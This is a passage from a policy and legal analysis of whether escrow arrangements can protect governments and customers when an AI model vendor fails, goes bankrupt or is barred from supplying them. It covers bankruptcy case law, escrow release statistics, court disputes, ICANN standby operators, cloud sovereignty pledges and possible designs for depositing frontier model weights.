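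Štorha concludes that escrow does not seem a viable protection against a vendor's bankruptcy, because of the stay, the bar on bankruptcy triggers and the power of sale. That seems too pessimistic for a well-drafted American agreement, but it is a fair warning about an agreement that only promises the source code "upon bankruptcy".

#### *Mission Product v. Tempnology*

Congress left trademarks out of section 365(n), and for thirty years courts disagreed about what happened to a trademark licence after rejection. The Supreme Court settled this by eight votes to one in *Mission Product v. Tempnology*. It held that rejection has the same effect as a breach of contract outside bankruptcy, so a licensor that rejects a contract cannot take back rights it has already granted. The reasoning in *Lubrizol* therefore no longer applies to licences that section 365(n) does not cover.

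Justice Kagan's opinion in *Mission Product Holdings, Inc. v. Tempnology, LLC* (U.S. Supreme Court, 2019) illustrates the rule with a photocopier. A dealer leases the machine to a law firm and promises to service it. If the dealer stops servicing it, the firm can keep using the copier and paying for it, or end the lease. The dealer cannot use its own breach as a reason to take the copier back, but the firm will have to find someone else to repair it.

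### German insolvency law

A government outside the United States cannot assume that its own law will apply. Ontario Hydro's contract specified the law of Ontario, but the vendor had filed for bankruptcy in the United States, and the court applied American bankruptcy law. Applying American law probably helps customers of American AI companies, because other countries may give licensees less protection.

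In Germany, section 103 of the Insolvency Code lets the insolvency administrator decide whether to perform a contract that neither side has completed. If the administrator declines, the customer can claim damages alongside the other creditors. Section 119 invalidates agreements that restrict the administrator's choice in advance. Štorha notes that German law has no specific rule for software licences when the licensor becomes insolvent. A licensee therefore has no equivalent of the American right to keep its licence in return for royalties, and its position can resemble Lubrizol's in 1985.

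Careful drafting helps in Germany too. In 2005 the Federal Court of Justice upheld a contract that transferred rights in a program's source code to the other party on termination for good cause, even though the developer had become insolvent before the termination. The parties had agreed on the transfer beforehand and had not made insolvency the trigger.

### Are model weights intellectual property?

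Section 365(n) covers only what the Bankruptcy Code defines as intellectual property. The definition includes trade secrets, patented or patentable inventions, patent applications, plant varieties, works of authorship protected by US copyright law, and mask works (the layout designs of computer chips). Each counts only to the extent that other law protects it. Congress wrote the list in 1988 without mentioning anything like model weights, so a licensee has to fit them into one of these categories.

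Trade secrecy is the most promising route to protection under section 365(n). Baker Donelson thinks a licence to weights protected as a trade secret likely qualifies. The developer must have taken reasonable measures to keep the weights secret, and the firm warns that a struggling company may have cut the security staff and spending it would need to prove this. An escrow deposit under strict confidentiality terms should be consistent with secrecy. If someone stole and published the weights, the developer could lose the trade secret and its licensees could lose their easiest route to section 365(n), though they could easily find a copy of the weights.

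The argument from copyright is weaker. US copyright law requires a human author, and in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) a federal appeals court upheld the refusal to register a work generated autonomously by a machine. That case concerned an AI system's output, not its weights, but weights may raise a similar problem because engineers choose the architecture, the data and the training method, while an automatic procedure sets the billions of individual numbers. A developer could argue that the engineers' choices amount to authorship, and a trustee could answer that no person selected any of the values.

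The software and documentation in the deposit are much easier to classify than the weights, since copyright ordinarily covers human-written code. AI-written code is more doubtful, though it may still qualify as a trade secret. A court could in principle hold that section 365(n) covers the serving stack but not the weights. The customer would then have to rely on *Mission Product* to argue that rejection did not cancel its existing right to use the weights, and it would lack the statutory rule that stops a trustee from interfering with the escrow agent.

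Lowenstein Sandler and VITA both recommend a clause declaring that the licensed material is intellectual property under the Bankruptcy Code. The clause is easy to add and makes it harder for the vendor to argue otherwise. It probably cannot settle the matter, because protection depends on law outside the Code and the creditors never agreed to the clause.

### Customers with only API access

Most customers have no licence to any weights, only access to a hosted model through an application programming interface (API), which connects their software to the vendor's servers. Section 365(n) applies only if the vendor is the "licensor of a right to intellectual property". The Code does not define that phrase as a whole, as Paul, Weiss observed in an article on distribution agreements.

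Calling the contract a "licence" may not help a customer much, since the court in *Prize Frize* looked at the substance of payments and not at their name. The customer could also point out that it received some client software from the vendor. Chafetz, Mushahwar and colleagues, in *AI Assets in Bankruptcy*, describe the API customer's interest as a contractual right of access, without possession or control of the underlying model. They are writing about bankrupt customers, but the description fits equally well when the vendor is bankrupt. Baker Donelson warns that a licence framed around access services may fall outside section 365(n).

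The *Silvaco* decision on object code supports the same conclusion. It held that running a program on your own computer does not use the secrets in its source code. Sending text to a model on someone else's computer is even less like using the secrets in its weights. The decision interpreted California trade secret law, so a bankruptcy court would not have to follow it.

Even if the customer won this argument, it would gain little. Section 365(n) would preserve its right to send requests, but the vendor would not have to keep the servers running, because rejection ends its duty to perform. *Mission Product* has the same limit. The law firm in the Court's example could keep using the photocopier because it was in the firm's office, but an API customer has nothing it can use without the vendor's servers.

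A government that wants protection if a developer goes bankrupt therefore has to negotiate more than access. It needs a present licence to run specified versions of the weights once they are released from escrow, a supplementary escrow agreement and a separately stated royalty. The weights could be released if the developer fails to provide the service for a set number of days. Developers have strong reasons to refuse such terms, but without them the government has very few rights for bankruptcy law to protect.

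The customer's position is worse when the supplier doesn't own the model. A small company may sell the tax agency a letter-writing tool built on another developer's weights. As Chafetz and colleagues note, bankruptcy does not enlarge a debtor's rights, so an escrow agreement with that company cannot give the agency weights that the company had no right to share. The company could also lose its own right to use the model. Under section 365(c), some federal appeals courts do not let a bankrupt licensee keep a nonexclusive licence without the licensor's consent, even if it doesn't plan to transfer the licence. Others do, so the tool's survival could depend on where the company files for bankruptcy.

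### What remains unsettled

No reported decision appears to have tested section 365(n) on model weights. Morgan Lewis' *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* (2026) calls the intersection of AI and bankruptcy "largely uncharted territory" and finds virtually no cases to offer guidance. Builder.ai's insolvency, the best-known so far, mostly concerned alleged fraud. Law360's *If Your AI Vendor Goes Bankrupt* (2026) says the Code and bankruptcy practice have yet to adapt fully. Chafetz and colleagues ask whether Congress should amend the Code, but they exclude debtors that both develop an AI model and provide the platform for it, a category that would include a bankrupt frontier developer.

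Lawyers have nonetheless started to recommend escrow for AI models. The law firm Baker Donelson reports that escrow of source code or model weights "triggered by insolvency events" is becoming more common as more vendors fail. But if insolvency is the only release condition, a trustee can challenge it under section 365(e), and the customer may spend the first months of the bankruptcy arguing about the clause while the service is down.

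## How escrow has worked in practice

Escrow agents know how many deposits they release but publish few figures, and nobody seems to track what customers do with the code afterwards. Most published figures come from companies that sell escrow. A few court judgments and public programmes provide more detail on individual cases.

### How often agents release deposits

The most useful release rate comes from NCC Group, the British company that long owned the agent now called Escode. In 2008 its operational director for escrow, Jon Leigh, said "no more than about 50 a year" of the 8,000 agreements it managed led to a release. According to Out-Law News (2010), NCC reported a 150 percent rise in releases in 2009, during the recession. NCC would not disclose the number of releases, but if there were 50 in 2008, there would have been about 125 in 2009.

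This is roughly 0.6 percent of agreements in an ordinary year and 1.6 percent in a bad one. A customer's risk adds up over the years it uses the software, so its total risk is higher than the annual rate. If every year carried the same risk, the chance of a release during a ten-year licence would be about 6 percent at the lower rate and 15 percent at the higher one. These estimates are rough because they are based on an approximate figure an executive gave in an interview.

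Iron Mountain published a trend in release requests but not the total number. In the Association of Corporate Counsel's *Implementing a Best Practice Technology Escrow Program for Your Organization’s IP* (2006), a webcast that Iron Mountain sponsored, the company's strategist Frank Bruno said that requests had risen 61 percent from the previous decade, with the current decade only half over. Bruno attributed much of the rise to growth in the number of software licences, so it is weak evidence of the risk to any one customer. In 2009 Iron Mountain announced the same percentages of faulty deposits that the webcast had given, apparently without updating them.

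The two companies gave similar reasons for releases. Iron Mountain ranked loss of support first, vendors ceasing operations second, and bankruptcy third. Bruno's explanation was that bankruptcy costs money, so a small developer may close without filing for it. NCC Group's *Please Release my Escrow* (2021) reports that bankruptcy was the leading cause at the end of the dot-com boom, but that lack of support had overtaken it by 2018. Lack of support often follows a merger, when the new owner discontinues a product. A customer whose agreement allows release only on bankruptcy is therefore not protected against lack of support, the most common problem.

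Few releases seem to end in a formal dispute. NCC Group's *7 Myths about Software Escrow Debunked* (2021) reports that 0.688 percent of releases went to arbitration over two decades, which would be about one every three years at fifty releases a year. The company does not explain how it calculated the figure, which may well leave out customers who gave up when the vendor objected. It may also leave out lawsuits, and Bruno said in the webcast that many parties skip arbitration and go straight to court.

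Bruno also said that a bankruptcy case had never stopped Iron Mountain from making a release, though the company had a service to sell. Štorha is much more pessimistic, but relies on legal analysis, not a count of releases. Both may be partly right, because a trustee has little reason to spend money fighting over code that no buyer wants. The weights of a frontier model would be among a bankrupt developer's most valuable assets, so the trustee would have much more reason to fight their release.

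### What customers do with released code

Many customers don't think seriously about what is in the deposit until they ask for it. NCC Group describes licensees who ask the vendor for missing items during the release, when the business relationship is ending and the vendor has little reason to help. The escrow agreement also ends once the agent has processed the release, so the customer can't expect later updates under it.

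Agents do report some successes. Bruno described a film production company, whose contract had included verification, that quickly got its special-effects technology working again after the vendor quit. NCC Group's *The Case for Technology Escrow* describes a publishing company that obtained a software developer's code after the developer ran out of money. The product accounted for a good part of the publisher's business, and the publisher wanted to maintain it and keep selling it.

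Hiring the vendor's former staff appears to be common. NCC Group says more than half of the companies it spoke to about recent releases had done so. Bruno recommended including the names and home addresses of key technical people in the deposit, and said these were often missing. The webcast's moderator, Christopher Ekren of Sony Electronics, called an escrow agreement "absolutely worthless" to a customer without people who can work on the code. JPMorgan Chase's standard vendor contracts gave the bank the right to hire the vendor's employees after a release.

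These accounts show that escrow can work, but not how often it does. An escrow agent has good reason to publicise a success like the film company's, but not a case in which a customer received the code and couldn't use it.

### FilmFlex v Piksel

Fieldfisher's *Source code escrow does it work* calls escrow cases "as instructive as they are rare". In one of the best documented, an English dispute, the court refused the customer early access to the code in December 2014, but the customer won at trial about two months later.

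FilmFlex supplied film streaming to companies such as Virgin Media, using a platform that Piksel had built for it. Under their 2012 contract, Piksel owned the code written before 24 June 2011, while FilmFlex owned the code written afterwards and had a broad licence to use and modify Piksel's. Piksel had to deposit the source code with NCC. One of the release conditions, unusually generous to the customer, let FilmFlex have the code if it appointed another company to work on the platform.

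In May 2014 Vubiquity, a competitor of Piksel, bought FilmFlex. That September FilmFlex asked Piksel for the newer code and received a file that it considered useless. On 17 November it appointed another developer, Aditi, and this appointment met the release condition. A week later it applied to the High Court. FilmFlex wanted Aditi to begin studying the code before the trial. Virgin Media, which accounted for about 90 percent of FilmFlex's revenue, wanted to start selling films as well as renting them, and FilmFlex feared losing the work to a competitor.

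In *Filmflex Movies Ltd v Piksel Ltd*, the judge refused this first request (Barling, 2014). Both sides agreed that FilmFlex had an arguable case, so the decision depended on the harm each might suffer before the trial. FilmFlex had already estimated some of its losses, including $2.5 million for a replacement system and more than £2 million in profit over five years, and Piksel's accounts suggested that it could pay damages. Piksel's possible loss was harder to measure because Aditi was at least a potential competitor. Aditi had promised to return or destroy the code on FilmFlex's instructions, but it could not "unlearn" what it read, and the court could not police what Aditi's programmers remembered.

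A week later the court ordered a fast trial, which took place on 17 and 18 February 2015. By then the main problem was that the parties had signed two documents with different release conditions. The escrow agreement used NCC's standard form, which provided for release if Piksel became insolvent, closed or failed to keep the software up to date, but not if FilmFlex hired another developer. Piksel argued that the escrow agreement had replaced the earlier list because the parties had signed it later. Its barrister told the court that FilmFlex was therefore entitled to release only under the escrow agreement, and that none of that agreement's conditions had been met.

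Rose (2015) rejected this argument. The escrow agreement determined when FilmFlex could demand the code from NCC without Piksel's help. The main contract determined when Piksel had to join FilmFlex in telling NCC to release it, and that condition had been met. If the documents did conflict, the terms the parties had written themselves should prevail over a printed form. The form still contained provisions for a vendor that was an individual or a partnership, even though Piksel was a company.

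FilmFlex also won on two grounds that did not depend on escrow. First, the contract gave it "access" to the source code on request. Piksel took this to mean looking at the code on Piksel's servers, but the judge held that it included a right to a copy, because FilmFlex needed one to change anything in about three million lines of code. She accepted a comparison with hotel guests, whose access to a swimming pool naturally includes swimming in it. Second, she held that even if the access clause had not given FilmFlex this right, its ownership of part of the code and its licence to modify the rest would have implied it.

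*Giving meaning to source code escrow agreements*, a legal blog post, discussed the trial ruling by March 2015, so FilmFlex had established its right about half a year after first asking for the code and about three months after going to court. This was quick for litigation, but Piksel was solvent, the court had expedited the trial and the facts were largely agreed. A government that lost access to a hosted model would probably find three months far too long.

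Pinsent Masons' *Psychometric Services v Merant International* describes an earlier English case in which a customer had a contractual right to the source code of software that Merant was developing for it. Mr Justice Laddie ordered Merant to hand over the code before trial, without making a final decision on the contract, because the customer would otherwise almost certainly have gone into liquidation. The claim seems to have rested on the development contract alone, with no escrow agent involved.

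Money could compensate FilmFlex if it won, whereas Merant's customer might not have survived until the trial. A government that depended on a model for an essential public service could argue that it was more like Merant's customer. But the developer would argue, as Piksel did, that disclosure is irreversible, and a judge would have to take that argument very seriously for frontier model weights.

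### The argument that escrow is futile

*Source Code Escrow* (Mezrich, 2001) argues that escrow may be unnecessary despite its popularity, citing the life of the software, how rarely code is released from escrow and the move towards open source. It also finds deficiencies in the confidentiality, liability and indemnity terms that agents offer. These matter particularly to the vendor, who bears most of the loss if an agent leaks the code but has capped its liability at a small amount.

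The argument from short product life is stronger for frontier models than it was for the business software of 2001. Some companies still run twenty-year-old accounting programs, but a frontier model can fall behind within months. A deposit that nobody updates would soon contain a model the customer no longer wanted. The argument from open source applies in much the same way, since a government that can do its work with an open-weight model can download the weights and doesn't need an escrow agent.

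The rarity of releases is a weaker objection, since people insure buildings against fire even though few burn down. Bruno estimated in the Association of Corporate Counsel webcast that escrow with verification might cost $7,000 to $15,000, although later in the session he suggested budgeting up to $20,000 for verification. He also described a food service company that had to spend an unbudgeted $15 million to replace ten critical applications after their vendors disappeared. Even at NCC's lower release rate, escrow could easily be worth buying for a program that would cost millions to replace, provided the deposit worked.

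A different reply is that escrow helps customers mostly without a release, by giving them the leverage over support that Raymond describes. Bruno advised customers to use escrow as "teeth" for their service agreements. Suppose the tax agency from the earlier example has waited six weeks for a repair. If the agency can only sue for damages, the vendor may reasonably guess that it won't bother. But the vendor has a good reason to send an engineer if another two weeks' delay would give the agency the source code, because it would risk losing both a trade secret and the maintenance income.

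Customers can also use this leverage to keep the deposit current. Bruno suggested that before paying an annual invoice, a customer should check that the version in escrow matches the one it is using, and withhold payment until the vendor corrects any difference. This takes little effort and does not require the customer to prove that a release condition has been met.

Some indirect evidence supports this reply. Joint instruction, in which the vendor and customer together tell the agent to release the deposit, was the third most common reason for a release in NCC Group's 2018 ranking. Some of those vendors may have agreed because they expected to lose a dispute, though others may have wanted to discontinue a product on good terms. FilmFlex also used its escrow terms as leverage to free itself from a supplier that was still in business. But nobody seems to have compared the support given to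 customers with and without escrow, and agents' statistics would not include faults that vendors fixed for fear of a release.

The threat is credible only if the vendor believes the customer could use the deposit. A bank with its own programmers can plausibly take over a payroll program. A ministry with no suitable chips and no engineers who understand the serving stack would have much less leverage over a frontier developer, because the developer would know the ministry still needed its help.

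### North Carolina's voting machines

In the November 2004 election, electronic voting machines in Carteret County, North Carolina, lost more than 4,400 votes. The state legislature responded in 2005 with a law that made escrow a condition of selling voting systems in the state. Vendors had to deposit all software relevant to the setup and operation of their systems, including source code, build scripts and object libraries, and list the programmers who had created it. A wilful violation was a felony, and each violation could bring a civil penalty of up to $100,000.

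The deposit was meant to protect the counties if a vendor failed, and also to allow the voting machines to be inspected. The state therefore had a reason to want every component, since a fault in the operating system could also affect a vote count.

Diebold Election Systems objected that it could not comply. Its machines used other companies' software, including Microsoft Windows, and it had neither the Windows source code nor the right to deposit it. It also said it could not identify every programmer who had worked on such components. In November 2005 Diebold went to court for protection from the law's penalties and obtained a temporary order. Joyce McCloy, a local campaigner for verifiable voting, opposed it with help from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. At the end of the month a judge dismissed the case, which left Diebold exposed to prosecution if it sold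 machines without a complete deposit.

A few days later the state elections board certified Diebold anyway, along with two other vendors, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation challenged the decision. The escrow requirement remained in the law, and Diebold withdrew from the state before the end of December. Counties bought their machines from another vendor, Election Systems & Software.

Diebold's objection was partly sound, and the law could have addressed it by exempting standard components, as the FilmFlex contract did with "off the shelf software". A county could still have kept its machines running, since it could buy another copy of Windows, but the escrow would not have allowed a full inspection. A legislature that requires escrow therefore has to decide whether it mainly wants to keep systems running or to allow full inspection.

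North Carolina could do without Diebold because another company was willing to sell voting machines there. A government that imposed a similar rule on frontier developers would have few other suppliers, and a developer might give up one government's business rather than deposit its weights.

### Domain names and standby operators

The domain name system has gone further than most industries in preparing for a supplier's failure. People buy web addresses from a registrar, a retailer that keeps the customer's details. A separate company, the registry, runs the central database for each ending, such as .com or .org. ICANN, which coordinates the system, has contracts with both registrars and registries.

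RegisterFly, an American registrar, collapsed in early 2007 during a fight between its owners. Customers couldn't renew or transfer their domain names, and some lost them. ICANN's standard contract already provided for registrars to submit copies of their customer records, but ICANN had not set up a working escrow programme and had to go to court to obtain RegisterFly's data. In May the registrar GoDaddy agreed to take over about 850,000 of the names.

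ICANN set up its escrow programme later that year and chose Iron Mountain as the main agent. Iron Mountain was also an accredited registrar, so it would be holding other registrars' customer records. It maintained that this was not a conflict of interest, citing its internal controls and the separation of its operations. In *Information regarding Data Escrow*, a message to a registrars' mailing list, Nevett (2007) agreed with another member that ICANN should push Iron Mountain to give up its accreditation. A cloud provider that offered to hold a rival AI developer's weights would probably face the same objection.

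A copy of the customer records is useful when a registrar fails, because hundreds of other registrars can take over the accounts. A registry failure is more urgent because, if the registry's servers stop responding, every website and email address under its domain ending can eventually become unreachable. So when ICANN began adding hundreds of new endings in 2013, it arranged for emergency back-end registry operators, which are companies that already run registries and have agreed to take over another at short notice.

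ICANN's contracts set measurable thresholds for an emergency, such as a registry's name servers being down for a total of four hours in a week, or its registration system for twenty-four. ICANN can then obtain the latest deposit from the escrow agent and give it to the emergency operator. The operator loads the records into its own system, and a change to the internet's root zone, the top-level directory, directs queries to its servers. The first new registries also had to provide a financial guarantee, such as a letter of credit, to fund three years of basic operations after a failure.

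ICANN first activated the arrangement in December 2017, for .wed, a domain ending intended for couples' wedding websites. Nominet, which runs the British .uk registry, took over from the failing operator, Atgron. The transfer showed that the legal and technical steps could work in a real case. But .wed had very few registered names, so the transfer was a weak test of how those steps would work for a large registry.

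The standby operator supplies most of what a stored copy lacks. It has running servers and staff who know how to use them, and it can practise loading a deposit while the original registry can still answer questions. A rehearsal may reveal that an encryption key is missing or that a transfer takes two days instead of two hours. ICANN can also redirect users to the new operator without the failed registry's cooperation.

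Standby operation is easier for registries than it would be for AI models. All registries do much the same work, and ICANN requires them to deposit their data in a standard format. A company that runs .uk can therefore run .wed on the system it already has. Frontier developers have no equivalent standard for their serving stacks, so a standby operator would have to prepare for each developer's model separately and keep expensive hardware available for it.

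### Builder.ai

Builder.ai, a London company backed by Microsoft, used AI tools and human programmers to build apps for customers, and offered to host and maintain them. In May 2025 it announced that it was entering insolvency proceedings after a lender seized most of its cash. Its American parent, Engineer.ai Corp., filed for chapter 7 bankruptcy in Delaware in June.

There seems to be no public count of what customers lost. Those still waiting for an app stood to lose their advance payments, while those with finished apps faced the end of hosting and maintenance. A customer with its own copy of the code and data could hire another developer and move the app elsewhere. Other customers had to get the code and data from a company that was closing or pay to have the app rebuilt. An ordinary escrow of the app's source code, data and hosting instructions could have helped these customers, but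 AI model weights would have been of little use to them.

Builder.ai's bankruptcy settled little about AI assets because, as Baker Donelson explains, it was largely about allegations of fraud and exaggerated AI capabilities. Investors and creditors wanted to know whether the company had misrepresented its revenue and technology, and they did not need a ruling on whether a customer could keep using a model or whether section 365(n) covers weights. A judge is much more likely to face those questions in the first bankruptcy of a company whose main asset is a valuable model of its own.

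## Designs for escrowing frontier model weights

Detailed public proposals to escrow the weights of a closed frontier model are hard to find. Escrow companies sell "AI escrow", but it usually excludes those weights. Policy writers who want governments to control their own supply of AI mostly recommend open-weight models or firmer contracts. A government that wanted frontier weights in escrow would have to assemble its own design from these ideas and a few precedents in cloud computing.

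### Who has proposed what

Among researchers, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) come fairly close to proposing escrow in *Sovereign by necessity?*. They advise governments to store the weights of fallback models locally, with enough computing capacity to run them, because a producer country can close a download site as easily as an API. But they mean open-weight models or models a government has licensed. For access to closed frontier models, they recommend agreements between governments that include consultation before any restriction, "enforceable continuity guarantees" and fallback purchase rights. Such a purchase right could be written to cover a copy of the weights.

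*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that the US government needs open-weight models that no vendor can withdraw and that it could fine-tune on classified data in facilities cut off from outside networks. Such models would replace the closed developer rather than insure against its failure.

Two other proposals are for middle powers, countries rich enough to buy frontier AI but not to build it. Both would secure access through contracts and alternative suppliers, without an escrow deposit. Leicht's *Import Imperatives* suggests high-security national data centres with matching contracts from developers, plus a slightly weaker developer in an allied country as a joint fallback. Chatham House recommends bilateral agreements that set out access guarantees and the conditions for suspending them, along with substitute suppliers negotiated in advance.

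The proposals that use the word "escrow" come mainly from people who sell escrow services. ITWeb's *Is escrow necessary or relevant to AI?* (2026) is a promotional article by Guy Krige, legal counsel at the South African escrow agent Escrowsure. Krige wants customers to have "minimum viable sovereignty", meaning enough control to keep operating if a supplier fails. The suggested deposit includes model files, fine-tuned parameters, prompts and instructions for running the system. An anonymous web article, State of AI's *AI Exit Clauses and Model-Weight Escrow*, offers companies little more than a sentence of advice, suggesting quarterly deposits of fine-tuned weights and training datasets.

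The US government has set a goal that escrow might serve. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs national security agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The memorandum does not mention escrow. Agencies must, as far as the law allows, end contracts with a company that repeatedly acts against the policy, though they can grant exceptions of up to a year. Ending a contract may deter other vendors, but it leaves the agency without the model.

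### What commercial agents offer

The escrow company Codekeeper publishes the most detailed commercial terms. Its page *AI escrow. Secure your AI stack end to end* lists prices starting at $599 a month for one AI application, plus a $499 setup fee, so the first year costs at least $7,687. A plan at $1,019 a month also includes as many as four test rebuilds a year. The deposit can include application code, models, deployment settings, prompts, agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks) and the workflows that connect them to other systems. Codekeeper copies these every day.

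However, Codekeeper says on the same page that a customer cannot deposit the weights of a model it uses through a provider. The model stays with the company that hosts it, and the deposit contains what the customer or its supplier built around it. Codekeeper's *What is AI escrow?* is less clear, because it lists "foundation models and weights" as the first layer of a complete deposit and only later notes that ownership normally remains with the model's developer.

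For the tax agency with the letter-writing tool, the deposit would hold the tool's prompts and templates, and the settings that send each letter to the model. These would be useful if the small company that built the tool closed. If the model's developer withdraws the model, the agency can move the prompts to another one, but it will have to test them again and probably rewrite some.

Fine-tuned weights are a partial exception. The agency may have paid to train the model further on its own letters, and it may own the resulting changes. But developers often store fine-tuning as a small set of adjustments to a much larger base model, and an escrow agent holding only the adjustments would have nothing to apply them to. A contract for quarterly deposits of fine-tuned weights should therefore specify whether the base model is included. If the base is a closed frontier model, it almost certainly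 won't be.

Codekeeper also offers a continuity service, from $1,799 a month, that keeps an application's hosting and other mapped services paid for while the customer recovers. The service can keep a rented server running after the tool's supplier goes bankrupt, but it cannot restore access to a model that a frontier developer has switched off. The company concedes in *What the Fable 5 shutdown teaches every business that runs on AI* that an escrow term is worth only "what was deposited and tested behind it". By that standard, the ordinary commercial product protects a customer's own work fairly well but offers hardly any protection for the frontier model it relies on.

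### Four places to keep a copy

The possible designs differ mainly in who holds the deposit. The terms below are illustrative, since no government appears to have published such an agreement.

| Design | What the developer provides | Who holds it | Who can call for it | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial agent | Weights, serving stack and instructions | An escrow company | The department named in the contract | The service has stopped for ten days |
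| Government vault | The same, encrypted | A national security agency, with the keys held elsewhere | A minister, with an arbitrator's approval | An essential public service has lost the model |
| Ally's territory | The same | A repository in a third country | The dependent government | A foreign order stops the developer from serving it |
| Running copy | A working installation, with repair materials held by an agent | A government-controlled data centre | The department already has the model and can request the repair materials | The developer has stopped maintaining it |

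A commercial escrow agent is the most familiar choice and probably the easiest for a developer to accept, because the agent has no use for the model. But escrow companies built their businesses on storing source code, and few would be ready to guard something that hostile governments want to steal. An agent would also have to obey local law, so if its government banned the developer from supplying a foreign customer, the agent would have good reason to refuse a release until a court or licensing office allowed it.

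A government that kept escrowed weights in its own vault would be both their custodian and the party entitled to them. A developer would reasonably worry that the government might open the vault during a dispute and argue about the release condition afterwards. The usual solution is to encrypt the weights and give the keys to someone else. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a similar arrangement, in which an oversight body would hold the key to newly trained weights. In the United States, developers could make such deposits during pre-release testing. An executive order issued in June calls for a framework in which developers give the government access to models for up to thirty days before release, as De Mooy (2026) explains in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*. But access for testing does not require a copy of the weights, and the government would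 need separate permission to keep one.

Leicht points out that a country cannot stockpile AI capability, because every answer needs computing power when someone asks for it. This weakens the case for any vault, since stored weights are of no use without computers to run them. Woodward and Rogoyski accordingly want storage and inference capacity to go together, and they estimate that domestic capacity for government and critical infrastructure would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars.

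A copy in an ally's territory is meant for a country that fears an order from the developer's own government. The order of June 2026 showed why this is difficult because, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, it required a licence before the developer could provide its two most advanced models to any foreign person anywhere. A deposit abroad would probably need the exporting government's approval before shipment, and that approval should cover later release as well as storage. Otherwise, the copy could be stored in a friendly country where nobody could lawfully help run it. The host would also need to promise, preferably by treaty, not to seize the deposit or block its release under pressure from the exporting country.

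The host could be the country that wants the protection, but a third country may be more acceptable to the developer. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes the June order and the US government's early access to new models as signs that decisions about access are moving into national security policy. A US administration that treats access as a national security matter is unlikely to approve an export just because the recipient describes it as escrow.

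The running copy differs most from ordinary escrow. The developer installs the model in a data centre that the government controls, and the government uses it every day. If the developer closes or stops cooperating, nobody has to prove a release condition to keep the model running. If the developer went bankrupt, the government would be in the position of the law firm in *Mission Product*, which already had the photocopier in its office. Daily use also tests the copy better than annual verification, since missing files and expired passwords show up while the developer's engineers can still fix them.

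A government that uses the model every day can still depend on the developer. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* describes security-cleared OpenAI engineers helping the government, with cleared safety and alignment researchers "in the loop". If the developer's staff hold the only administrator passwords, or the software has to renew a licence from the developer's servers each month, the developer can switch off the government's local copy. The contract would have to rule out such arrangements, and the government would have to practise running the system without the developer's staff.

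A running copy can be combined with a conventional escrow. The government doesn't need the training code or records of the training data for everyday use, and the developer may be more willing to leave these with a commercial agent than to give them to the government. The agent would release them only if maintenance ended. This arrangement best meets the aim of NSPM-11, but it is the most expensive, and it requires the developer to place its weights on somebody else's machines from the start.

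### Release conditions particular to AI

Developers routinely retire a model and move customers to its successor. A customer may find that the successor scores better on public tests but is worse at its own work. Codekeeper's explainer suggests several release conditions for this situation:

- the provider withdraws or replaces a model without adequate transition time;
- the price rises by more than an agreed amount within a set period;
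- new terms restrict the customer's use of its fine-tuned model or training data;
- the model's performance stays below agreed benchmarks;
- the provider ends the particular version or type of API access that the customer needs.

A frontier developer would be very unlikely to accept all of these conditions. Developers often retire model versions, so a condition triggered by any retirement would eventually release almost every model the company makes. A narrower condition could apply only if the developer withdrew a version before an agreed date and offered no replacement that passed the customer's tests. The customer might also accept a few more months of hosted access instead of a release of the weights.

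Price is an awkward release condition for the same reason. A lower price cap or the right to leave the contract would compensate the customer without exposing the weights. A government might still want a release if a price rise were so large that it amounted to a refusal to supply, but the contract would need to specify how large.

A performance condition has to allow for chance variation in the model's score. Suppose the tax agency checks 500 randomly chosen letters each month and the model normally gets 90 percent right. The standard error, which measures how much the score varies by chance, is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 500), or about 1.3 percentage points. A score of 88 percent could easily be due to chance. Scores below 85 percent two months in a row would be very unlikely to be, provided the letters had not become more difficult. The parties would also have to agree on who grades the letters and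 keep the model's instructions the same throughout.

Disputes over permitted uses are harder to turn into a release condition. A government may believe that a use is lawful while the developer's policy forbids it. If the developer's refusal triggered a release, the government could get around any restriction by requesting a forbidden use. If a refusal never triggered a release, the developer could cut off unrelated work to win the dispute. A compromise would let the government continue the uses that both sides had accepted before the dispute while an arbitrator decided about the new one. The released copy could come with the same limits, but the developer might not be able to enforce them on a copy it no longer runs, which is probably its strongest reason to refuse such an arrangement.

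An order from the developer's own government to stop supplying the model needs a separate release condition. Conditions based on bankruptcy or breach of contract don't fit well, because the developer is solvent and may want to continue the service. The parties could name "a legal prohibition on supply lasting more than fourteen days" as the event that releases the weights. This would be easy to prove, but a court in the developer's country might well refuse to enforce a clause designed to defeat a national security order.

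### Precedents from cloud computing

Two American cloud companies have already made commitments about their code to European customers who fear that Washington could order their services suspended. In April 2025 Microsoft promised to challenge in court any order to suspend its cloud operations in Europe. If it lost, European partners would keep the services running. Microsoft said it would store backup copies of its code in a secure repository in Switzerland and give those partners the legal rights they needed to use it.

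Microsoft's pledge is the nearest precedent for keeping a copy in a third country. It covers code, which is intended for partners with data centres and staff to use if Microsoft fails to overturn a legal order. But the pledge gives the code to the partners, so an ordinary customer cannot demand it. Microsoft also made the pledge voluntarily, and such a pledge is only as strong as the contracts that implement it.

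Amazon took a different approach for its European Sovereign Cloud, a separate group of data centres that opened in Germany in January 2026. Authorised employees who live in the European Union have independent access to a replica of the source code needed to maintain the services. Amazon designed the cloud to keep operating even if it lost its connection to the rest of the world. This arrangement resembles a running copy more than an escrow, since the people who would need the code already work with it. But Amazon still owns the business, and no independent agent decides when a customer may have the code.

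Neither commitment promised customers the weights of other companies' models. This matters because the June order also cut off businesses that used the affected models through major cloud platforms, as Woodward and Rogoyski point out. The order applied to the developer, so the platforms' own plans could not keep the models available.

theCUBE Research reports that Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI surveyed commercial "sovereign AI" products in July 2026 and found that they reconfigure dependence instead of eliminating it. Microsoft's and Amazon's arrangements fit that description. They make a customer less dependent on an office in the United States, but more dependent on a European partner or subsidiary that only the American company can supply with new code.

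#### Anthropic's preservation pledge

In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it had publicly released, and of any model it put to significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It wanted to be able to make old models available again. It also gave reasons that had little to do with business continuity, including research on past models and uncertainty about whether models have interests that matter morally.

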